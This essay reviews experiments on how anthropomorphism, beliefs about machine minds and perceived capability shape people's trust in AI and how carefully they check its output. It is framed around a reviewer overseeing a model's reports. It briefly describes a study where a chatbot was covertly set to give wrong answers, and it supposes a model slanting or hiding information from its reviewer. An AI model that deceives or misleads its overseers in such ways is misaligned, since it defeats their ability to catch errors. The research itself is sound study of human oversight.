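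People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate, although the information was the same. The system's use of "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one context. This result gives little support to critics of chatbots that say "I", but people may have stopped noticing an introduction that came before every answer.

A later paper, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), reports whether participants intended to check the answers. It reanalyses data from 1,485 people in the same experiment, so its results are not an independent confirmation. Each participant had seen 20 answers on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. One question was whether it is safe to take Topamax, a prescription drug, with Tylenol. After each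 answer, participants said whether they would check it against another source.

Neither the voice nor the word "I" had a direct effect on people's intention to check once the analysis took their ratings of accuracy and risk into account. This is compatible with the argument that the voice reduces checking by making answers seem more accurate, because holding rated accuracy constant removes that effect. People who rated answers as more accurate did tend to be less inclined to check them. Each extra point on the four-point accuracy scale went with about 30 per cent lower odds of a more cautious answer about checking.

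But the voice had only a small effect on people's ratings, so any reduction in checking that it caused in this way was probably very small. The subject of the question mattered more. People were more willing to check answers about medication and health than answers about cooking, whether or not they had heard a voice. They seem to have considered how much a mistake could harm them, which they could do without having an opinion about machine minds.

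### When the advice gets worse

Misplaced trust does the most harm when a previously reliable system starts making mistakes. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents held up better, especially when people were more uncertain. In the pump office, a reviewer would therefore keep accepting a personable assistant's reports after she would have stopped accepting those of a plain one.

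But in the same experiments, the differences between the agents largely disappeared when they also behaved in human-like ways to repair trust. A plain computer could then keep people's trust about as well as an avatar. Someone who resists a human face may therefore still respond to human-like behaviour.

A replication did not confirm the main effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. They guessed alone, received a recommendation, said how much they trusted it and gave a final answer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong in four stages. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

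According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), first-person pronouns and emotional language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky, but they also raise expectations, so a single failure can cause more anger and lower satisfaction. An angry customer may still believe the next answer. But if disappointment makes people check later answers, someone who thought the machine had a mind could become more careful after its first visible error than someone who never expected much from it.

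### What people refuse to hand over

The evidence so far concerns people who see more mind in a machine. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) studied what people do when they see little. In one of their nine studies, 240 people read that either a supercomputer called CompNet or a committee of experts decided which prisoners to release on parole. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, where CompNet scored 1.80 and the committee 3.42. They thought CompNet was less able to think and plan than the committee (2.73 against 3.88) and almost unable to feel (1.20 against 3.70). These ratings of mind statistically explained part of the difference in acceptability.

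Participants' objection went beyond expecting the machine to decide badly. In another study, either a computer or a doctor chose risky surgery for an injured child, and the child recovered. People still found it less acceptable for the computer to have made the choice (2.71 against 3.43).

Bigman and Gray played people a recording in which a medical computer spoke expressively and described its emotions. People rated its capacity to feel somewhat higher than that of a computer with a flat voice (1.95 against 1.14), but they did not find it significantly more acceptable for the expressive computer to make decisions. The researchers suggest that a machine with feelings may also have unnerved people, which would have cancelled out any gain in acceptance.

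A better record made people more willing to choose the computer when they could compare it with a doctor. Seven per cent of participants chose the computer when both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent chose it when its success rate was 95 per cent. But when participants read about only one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference to how acceptable they found it. Overseers often can't make the comparison either, because they see the machine's output without a record of how well a person would have done.

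Bigman and Gray also tried giving the machine an advisory role. They asked 100 people to choose who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer.

Most of these people, then, preferred to have a human oversee the machine. This supports a modest version of the case, in which doubts about machine minds make people insist on human control. But Bigman and Gray's studies measured what people are willing to hand over to a machine, not how carefully they check what it produces. The story ends before the doctor reads the recommendation, and she might follow it every time. A hospital could keep a doctor in charge because everyone agrees that computers don't understand suffering, and the doctor could still approve recommendations between appointments without opening the scans.

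### Weak links

Giving a machine a human-like appearance doesn't always make it seem more human. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports an experiment in which an automated aid appeared either as an eye or as a human avatar with a face chosen to look competent and trustworthy. Participants found the two equally human-like. According to the paper, earlier studies tended to find that appearance had an effect when each person saw several versions, but not when each person saw only one. Most overseers use only one version of a system, so changing its appearance may affect them less than experiments with several versions suggest.

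A trait can also make a machine seem more human without raising trust as much. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0 and instructed to show different levels of various traits. Fifty-eight of the participants talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and rated them on seven-point scales. The warmest chatbots scored 1.31 points higher than the coldest on human-likeness, but only 0.60 points higher on trust. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, yet the most competent chatbots scored 2.31 points higher on trust than the least competent.

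The other 57 people talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Chatbots that appeared to share the user's feelings seemed more human, but people didn't trust them more. Chatbots that appeared to understand those feelings seemed more human and were also trusted more. Trust therefore depended mostly on whether the chatbot seemed competent. People who believe a chatbot feels nothing, but are impressed by its answers, would probably trust it about as much as anyone else.

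Descriptions have had even less effect than behaviour. Inie and colleagues tested the danger they warn about by showing 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, pairs of short pitches for fictional products. One pitch in each pair used human-like terms, and participants chose which product they would be more likely to trust or which would give better output. Overall, the human-like wording made no difference. The combination of product type and kind of wording seemed to matter more than whether the wording was human-like. Age was the only demographic factor related to people's preferences. An average effect of zero could therefore hide opposite effects in different groups. Participants also never saw the products' output, so they had nothing to check.

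Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and more questions. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

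Hou and colleagues analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across both technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. People's opinions could still change in one sitting. After reading articles about the dangers of AI, a further 97 participants had a less favourable view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. For the view of AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not.

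Defenders of the case can reasonably reply that a single reading is a poor test of language that people encounter every day for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that such exposure could have an effect. They also asked people for their opinions of AI in general, not whether they would accept a particular answer. Still, critics who want people to stop saying that models "think" don't yet have evidence that this would make anyone check more carefully. If a company wants its reviewers to doubt a model's reports, telling them what can go wrong looks more promising than changing the words it uses to describe the model.

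### More trust with a voice, more care without a mind?

Even if every link held, these experiments would show only that adding human-like features makes people trust a machine more. To support the case for disbelief, they would have to show that people who are convinced a machine has no mind catch more of its errors. People given the plain version of a machine are a poor substitute for such people, because they need not be disbelievers. Waytz and colleagues' participants gave the nameless self-driving car 5.86 out of 10 for perceived mind, so the experiment compared a car with some apparent mind to a car with more.

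Cohn and colleagues' later paper offers a rough comparison between people who see more and less mind in the same system. Members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less human-like, less conscious and less trustworthy than the average participant did, and its answers as less accurate, which fits the case for disbelief. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, don't fit the pattern, because they saw the system as more human-like than average but also rated its answers as less accurate. They may have had reasons for caution unrelated to machine minds.

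Although Generation Z was less trusting, age had no overall effect on people's intention to check answers once rated accuracy and risk were held constant. Younger people were more inclined to check answers about cooking, travel and careers, while older people were more inclined to check answers about health and medication, where mistakes can do more harm. The researchers had also chosen only accurate answers, so the younger participants had no errors to catch, and any answer they marked down out of extra doubt was correct.

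## The case that disbelief makes people careless

When people check a colleague's work, many of the faults they look for depend on the colleague having a mind. An engineer whose report recommends a pump supplier may have a friend at the firm or a grudge against its rival. She may also have been tired and copied a figure from the wrong column. A reviewer who knows her will watch for all of this. If a language model wrote the report, a reviewer who is sure that the model has no mind can rule out friendship, grudges and tiredness before reading it. With fewer faults to look for, the reviewer may check the report less carefully.

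Her reasoning is partly sound, because a model doesn't get tired. But the model can still copy from the wrong column, and it can favour a supplier without wanting to, for example if most of what it learned about pumps came from that supplier's brochures. Because she has ruled out the usual human causes of these faults, she may think she has ruled out the faults too.

### No motive, so no suspicion

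People who cheat usually want something. Someone who thinks machines want nothing can infer that a machine won't cheat her, and may then be less careful. The weak point is that the people who build and run the machine do want things.

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested whether people are less guarded with a machine. They asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was either a human or a machine. The agent found a flight and then asked for the participant's credit card details. People were more willing to give them to the machine. The researchers also measured how strongly each person believed that machines are more trustworthy than people (the machine heuristic). Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to give their details to the machine, but no more willing to give them to the human. According to Penn State's *People more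 likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, people who did not hold the belief treated the two agents alike.

Sundar suggests that people think a machine won't gossip or try to use their data illegally, and warns that whoever operates it might. However, the participants only said what they intended to do, and the experiment did not show that the machine was less safe than the human.

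Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, later developed a seven-item scale to measure how strongly people hold this belief. They also identified six sets of labels that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Some of these are negative, and a reviewer who thinks of a model as rigid might trust it with routine certificates but still check its report on an unusual valve. None of the six is about consciousness or feeling, so a high score doesn't show that someone denies machines a mind.

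Lowering one's guard matters most when something is visibly odd. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of offers that are too good to be true. The 855 American participants imagined shopping for a used car worth about $30,000. A salesman called Tim or a robot called Salesbot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000, without explaining the price. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated how much they suspected the seller and the dealership's manager of a hidden agenda, and how much they worried about the car.

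On a seven-point scale, participants rated Tim's self-interest at 5.28 and the robot's at 2.77. At the ordinary price, they suspected the two sellers about equally. At $5,000, they suspected the robot 1.12 points less than Tim. When the robot was selling, they also worried less about the car (by 0.53 points) and suspected the manager less (by 0.46). Their odds of buying at this price were 2.25 times as high with the robot as with Tim.

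The ratings of the car and the manager are the best evidence for the case. A robot without motives has no reason to lie about the brakes, but someone set the price at $5,000, and the robot's lack of motives doesn't explain why. Participants seem to have treated it as a reason to be less suspicious of the human manager and the car too. The low price still raised some suspicion, even when the robot offered it. The story never reveals whether anything was wrong with the car, so the people who bought it from the robot may have got a bargain.

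People may also accept worse terms from a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found in *Bad News?* that customers who received a worse offer than they expected were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if the offer came from an AI than if it came from a person. This was because customers inferred weaker intentions behind the AI's offer. In their example, a passenger takes an Uber downtown and finds that the ride home costs three times as much. If a person had set that price, the passenger might have thought them greedy.

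Customers saw stronger intentions in an AI when it was made to seem more human. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* therefore warns companies that a humanised AI can arouse suspicion when it delivers bad news or asks for sensitive information. This supports the view that seeing less of a mind in an AI makes people less wary of it.

Garvey and colleagues call the effect a "blind spot", but the passenger can see that the price has tripled and just minds it less. An overseer who minds an error less may still notice and correct it, so acceptance of a bad offer is only indirect evidence of careless checking.

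Experiments with real money give conflicting results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,658 people, who thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human. They also cite experiments in which people demanded more from a language model and rejected an AI's unfair offers more often. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes research in which people became less trusting and cooperative when an AI made decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was deciding.

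By contrast, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. The difference may partly depend on who stands to gain. Niszczota and Antoniou's language model divided the money on behalf of a person, so participants could blame that person for a mean offer. Ozkes and colleagues' participants were also more willing to give up money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. People can evidently keep the humans behind a machine in mind. If a pump manufacturer had supplied the model in the pump office, the reviewer could read its reports as warily as a salesman's, without believing that the model wanted anything.

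### No prejudice, so no outrage

Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications and found that it marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". People would probably consider a manager who did this sexist, but they may see the program as merely faulty, and people are less inclined to protest about a fault.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies based on the Amazon case. In one, 770 people read that an audit had found a company hiring almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had systematically rated women lower. Participants rated their outrage at 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. They also rated the specialist as more prejudiced than the algorithm (75 against 59), which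 statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

Another study came slightly closer to measuring whether people recognise the problem. It told 230 people about the same audit and asked whether the human specialist or the algorithm had discriminated against women and treated the sexes differently. The specialist scored 89 and the algorithm 80, although both had given women lower ratings. Participants also thought the algorithm was about twice as objective (51 against 25). People seem a little less ready to call a pattern discrimination when a machine produces it, even after being told what the audit found.

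Bigman and colleagues also asked 225 men whether rejected applicants should win a lawsuit for intentional discrimination. Participants thought the company was less liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had rated the applicants (49 versus 67). But the lawsuit required proof of intent, so some participants may have applied the law correctly. The researchers do not claim that weaker outrage is irrational.

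Overseers can stop discrimination without being outraged by it. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, who were also less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. The gap was largest among those who said they knew most about AI. But there was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to replace the person or algorithm, or in their combined support for an apology, an internal audit and efforts to hire more women. A study of 155 people could have missed a small difference, but this one found no sign that weaker outrage made them less willing to investigate.

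In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. People may therefore not see algorithms as less prejudiced in general.

One reason for such differences could be what people assume about an algorithm's makers. When Bigman and colleagues told participants that the makers had a reputation for treating women badly, participants thought the algorithm was about as prejudiced as a human and were just as outraged by it. They were much less outraged when told the makers had a good record on equality. So someone who is sure an algorithm has no mind can still see it as carrying out other people's prejudices.

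Denying a machine any intentions can also make people judge it more harshly. In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, Hidalgo describes experiments in which more than 6,000 Americans read about the same action by either a human or a machine. They were slightly harder on humans for unfairness, such as biased university admissions or plagiarised song lyrics. But when a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and ran over a pedestrian, they judged a self-driving car more harshly than a human driver. When an attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami failed, they judged the human favourably and the machine unfavourably.

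Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A person who tries to save a town and fails gets some credit for the attempt, but a machine without a mind gets none.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether perceived mind explains this. They analysed answers from 625 British participants, who read about "Alice", either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines varied in whether Alice could plan and act (agency) and whether she could feel (experience). Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and wrong her actions were in nine scenarios. The researchers fitted equations of this form to the ratings:

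wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × harm × intention

A large b means that people condemn a harmful outcome whether or not Alice intended it. For humans b was 0.204, for machines with high agency it was 0.215, and for machines with low agency it was 0.380. Setting harm to its maximum of 1, and intention to either 0 or 1, gives these predictions for how wrong people would think the action was:

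| | Severe harm by accident | Severe harm on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged machines with high agency much as they judged humans. They condemned machines with low agency more for accidents and less for deliberate harm, though the figures for deliberate harm are less certain because participants seldom thought an action was highly intentional. Whether the machine could feel made no consistent difference.

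If these results carry over to the pump office, a reviewer who denies that the model has any agency would be harsher than usual after a pump bursts and more lenient about a pattern of favouritism. But harshness at that point comes too late to count as oversight. The researchers in all of these experiments told participants what had happened, so nobody had to discover a problem.

### Mechanical, so nearly perfect

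People who think of a machine as a mechanism can reasonably expect it not to skip lines when tired or stop comparing figures when bored, the way people do. They may conclude that it will perform tomorrow as it did today, which is true of a pocket calculator. But it is a mistake to infer that a consistent machine is accurate, since a bathroom scale can read two kilos light every morning. Language models also lack a calculator's consistency, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

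The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues used the term "perfect automation schema" for the expectation that automation will perform almost perfectly. A schema is a ready-made set of expectations that affects what people notice and remember. This one makes an error stand out when people see it, and they may then lose trust in the machine altogether. Until they see one, the schema gives them little reason to look for errors.

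Checking less can be sensible when a reviewer expects few errors. Suppose a proper check of a report takes half an hour and finds any error. If she expects one report in ten to contain an error, she can expect to spend five hours checking for each error she finds. If she expects one in 200, that rises to 100 hours. She would be right to spend her time elsewhere if her estimate were correct and the errors were not too dangerous. The problem arises when she bases the estimate on her beliefs about machines in general instead of on this model's record.

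Experiments on automation bias have measured how a reliable aid affects people's checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave participants a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions, and the others did the task without one. People with the computer did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the computer did not report, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

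The experiment suggests that giving a person a good aid may not improve oversight, but it is weaker evidence about disbelief. Few participants can have thought that a 1990s flight monitor had a mind, so disbelief clearly did not keep them careful. But the experiment only compared having an aid with having none. To show that participants relied on the computer because it was a machine, the researchers would have needed a third group with an equally reliable human assistant, since people may well also stop watching the gauges when a trusted co-pilot is watching them.

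Shaw and Nave's experiments with faulty AI advice show that the problem persists with newer systems. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems with higher accuracy, whether they had read about the accuracy or seen it for themselves.

The same paper notes that experiments of this kind have usually restricted advice to a fixed format, such as a yes-or-no cue or a written explanation. A conversation could give people more evidence of an assistant's competence, but it could also sway them with rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. The reviewer can ask a model to defend its figures, which nobody could do with the flight monitor, and the answer may inform the reviewer or only reassure them.

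### A machine without vices need not have virtues

A machine without a mind wants neither to cheat nor to be right, so someone who reasoned only from its lack of a mind would have no view of its accuracy until she had seen its record.

Some of the evidence fits this neutral attitude. Garvey and colleagues found that customers gave an AI less blame than a person for a bad offer, but also less credit for a good one. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, taking away the motive by making an algorithm responsible, rather than a person, made judgments of a company milder in both directions. Participants judged the company less negatively for discrimination (54 against 60) and less positively for equality (42 against 51).

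The machine heuristic is a more favourable attitude, because people who hold it assume that machines are expert and fair. They could acquire it without any opinion about minds, for example from years of using calculators that were never wrong, or from thinking badly of other people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied content moderation (deciding which online posts to remove) and found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) make a similar connection in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*.

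The content moderation study also describes a negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. Political ideology and fear of AI were among the factors that predicted which of the two heuristics a person would apply. Disbelief in machine minds could lead to either. One reviewer may sign the report, reasoning that a mindless model can't favour anyone, while another may read every page, reasoning that the model can't tell a serious defect from a trivial one.

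People may trust a machine because they credit it with part of a mind. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants rated how decision-makers reach their choices, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 4.33 for a typical person and 8.35 for an AI. Another group played the ultimatum game, and those who thought they were playing against an AI made choices closer to the game-theoretic strategy, in which the player who receives an offer accepts anything above zero. The belief that AI relies on reason statistically explained the difference. If people accept a machine's offers because they think it reasons well, then persuading them that it doesn't reason might make them less likely to accept them.

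Most of the studies behind this case didn't test whether disbelief in minds causes the beliefs they measured. Sundar and Kim measured belief in the virtues of machines, Garvey and colleagues measured perceived intentions, and Bigman and colleagues usually measured perceived prejudice. Bigman and colleagues assume that people see less prejudice in an algorithm because they see less of a mind in it. That is plausible, but someone could also think an algorithm is unprejudiced because it works from data.

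Zhang and colleagues varied how much mind a machine appeared to have, and so did Bigman and colleagues in one of their studies. In that study, 737 people read about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against women. One version of the text compared the algorithm to a human who forms tastes and opinions, and the other called it a tool that computes. Participants rated the algorithm's human-likeness, which included whether it "has a mind", at 40 out of 100 for the first version and 20 for the second. They also rated it as more prejudiced for the first version (60 against 46), but their outrage was 52 for both. The researchers suggest that people are more forgiving towards a human-like machine, which would cancel the effect of seeing more prejudice in it. The finding that drivers blamed Iris less than the nameless car fits this explanation.

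Lebrun and colleagues found a similar pattern for suspicion. Some participants read that the robot could think on its own and set its own prices, while others read that it had limited independent thought and had to consult the manager. Participants rated the independent robot 0.88 points higher on self-interest, and those who saw more self-interest in the robot were slightly more suspicious. But overall, participants were not significantly more suspicious of the independent robot's offers. Seeing less of a mind in a machine does seem to make people see fewer bad motives in it, but it often doesn't make them less suspicious or less outraged.

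Even where that step holds, disbelief should affect some kinds of checking more than others. A reviewer who isn't worried about favouritism can still compare every pressure rating with its certificate, because she knows models misread tables. She is less likely to ask why one supplier's failed test appears in a footnote and a rival's in the opening paragraph. People normally attribute that kind of slant to a motive, and she has decided that the model has none. For the same reason, she may not expect a model to hide anything from her.

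## The case that beliefs about minds matter little

On a third view, people rely on an AI system mainly because they think it is good at the task and checking it seems to take a lot of effort, and their beliefs about its inner nature have little effect. For example, a reviewer may sign a report unread because the model's last forty reports were right, checking takes half an hour, and she wants to go home.

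A simple rule expresses this view. Suppose that a careful check always finds an error if there is one. Checking is then worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the report is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong report gets through, and C is the cost of the check. If one report in 50 is wrong and a missed error costs the company £5,000, signing a report unread carries an expected loss of £100, so it is worth spending £40 of the reviewer's time on a check. If only one report in 200 is wrong, the expected loss is £25 and the check isn't worth it.

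Nobody does this calculation before signing a report, but people may act roughly as if they did. The rule doesn't include beliefs about minds, so two reviewers who agree on p, L and C should check equally often, even if only one of them thinks the model is conscious. Such a belief can affect how often someone checks only by changing p, L or C, or by making that person depart from the rule.

### Losing confidence after an error

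Algorithm aversion looks like a problem for this view, because people who avoid a better algorithm aren't choosing the most capable option. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, on when people do this. In three, participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

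In most of the studies, some participants first saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whose predictions would determine their bonus. The model was always the better choice, since people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success and 90 to 97 per cent larger when they ranked states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen the human's results. Of those who saw both, 83 per cent had seen the model outperform the human.

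In all four studies that tested this, participants who saw the model's results lost confidence in it. Seeing a human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of those studies.

In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen its results expected about 15. The true number was 6. Seeing the model err therefore made people's expectations more accurate, though still far too high. But they still overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 9 right when the true number was about 2.

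Perceived capability doesn't fully explain these choices. People who had seen the model perform were about as confident in its predictions as in the human's, yet most chose the human. They may have wanted to use their own judgment. People were more willing to bet on the model in the one study where the alternative was another participant's predictions.

People don't always abandon a machine that makes mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

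Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the demonstration accurately reflected the tool's reliability, using the tool was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, so participants lowered their bids less than they should have. Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they could not choose to do the task without the machine.

Participants bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because someone who can draw a complicated diagram can nearly always draw a simple one. Participants should have reacted that way if they expected the tool to work like a human mind, but they seem mainly to have counted the failures. However, failures on easy diagrams did more to lower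 their expectations of how useful AI would be to them, so the type of mistake may have had some effect.

### Opposite preferences, the same disbelief

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, possibly because, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

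Presumably almost no one in either set of experiments believed that a formula for ranking states or predicting hit songs had a mind, so disbelief can't explain why some people avoided the algorithm and others preferred it. Whether they had seen it make errors and what alternative they had are better explanations. This is a good argument for the third view, but it only covers differences between situations. Disbelief could still affect how everyone treats algorithms, just as oxygen is necessary for any house to burn but doesn't explain why one burned down and its neighbour didn't.

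Difficulty also affects how much people rely on advice. Psychologists often measure this reliance as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated the number of people in photographs and then received advice. The advice differed only in its label, which attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. The experiments measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. Someone who guessed 100, received the advice "200" and changed her answer to 150 gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

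In the first experiment, the advice was always correct. On easy photographs, people gave it 0.11 more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a crowd. On difficult photographs, they gave both sources more weight, 0.13 more for the crowd and 0.17 more for the algorithm. In the second experiment, they clearly preferred the algorithm's advice only on difficult photographs. This fits the third view, because people's own guesses are less reliable on difficult photographs and counting the heads is more tedious. But Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty, so the effect may depend on the task.

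In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was slightly larger for advice from the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for advice from the crowd (0.11). Nobody told them which advice was bad, so they must have noticed that some of it looked wrong.

### Capability and personal treatment

Whether people want a machine to do a task also depends on what they think the task requires. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people took financial advice about as willingly from a computer as from a person, but much preferred a person's advice on dating. Participants saw financial decisions as objective and dating decisions as partly subjective, and expected computers to struggle with tasks that depend on emotion and intuition.

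Yet in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts of romantic attraction than to a person's. The two results may be compatible, because predicting whether someone will find a stranger attractive may seem more factual than advising that person whom to date.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, tried to explain such differences by combining 442 results from 163 studies with a total of 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only when they think both that the AI is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating each person as an individual.

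The meta-analysis measured preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive d means that people preferred the AI. When both conditions held, d was 0.27, and otherwise it was −0.50. Roughly, the average rating of the AI would be higher than 61 per cent of the ratings of the human in the first case, but higher than only 31 per cent in the second.

The supplement gives a separate figure for each combination of conditions, after removing eight extreme results:

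| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The same person can therefore be averse to AI in some uses and appreciate it in others. MIT's *How we really judge AI* says people judge AI "case by case". A reviewer might trust a model to compare pressure ratings but still want a human doctor to decide on her treatment.

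The two conditions are only a rough guide, because results varied widely. Even when both held, the supplement's estimates imply that about one new setting in five would produce an effect outside the range −0.14 to 0.67. The studies date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot. People also showed a weaker preference for AI in their behaviour than in their stated attitudes, and behaviour matters more for oversight.

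Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a modest average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21), based on 440 results from 76,142 people. It argues that this aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it.

### Copying the answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides evidence that people rely on AI to save effort, and it introduced the idea of cognitive surrender. The study used puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Many people first think it costs ten, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Checking such an answer takes a few seconds, so these puzzles should be a favourable test of human oversight.

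In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

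People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and about 32 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. Overall, people with the chatbot were more confident than those working alone, at 77 out of 100 against 65.

Copying the chatbot was more reasonable than this suggests. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50 per cent, slightly better than people did alone and with almost no effort. Participants also didn't know that the researchers had tampered with it. Shaw says in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that cognitive surrender doesn't imply that using AI is irrational, and that AI can improve judgment in many settings. But someone who copies every answer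 catches no errors, so copying can be a sensible way to solve puzzles and still be useless for overseeing a machine.

The third experiment gave 238 of its 450 participants more reason to answer correctly. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The percentages below cover the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They allow a rough calculation of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), treating each of the chatbot's answers as an output to accept or reject.

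| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Payment and feedback made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Participants were also more likely to solve a puzzle without the chatbot (64 per cent against 42), so they probably worked harder on the puzzles. The calculation pools different people, and the experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

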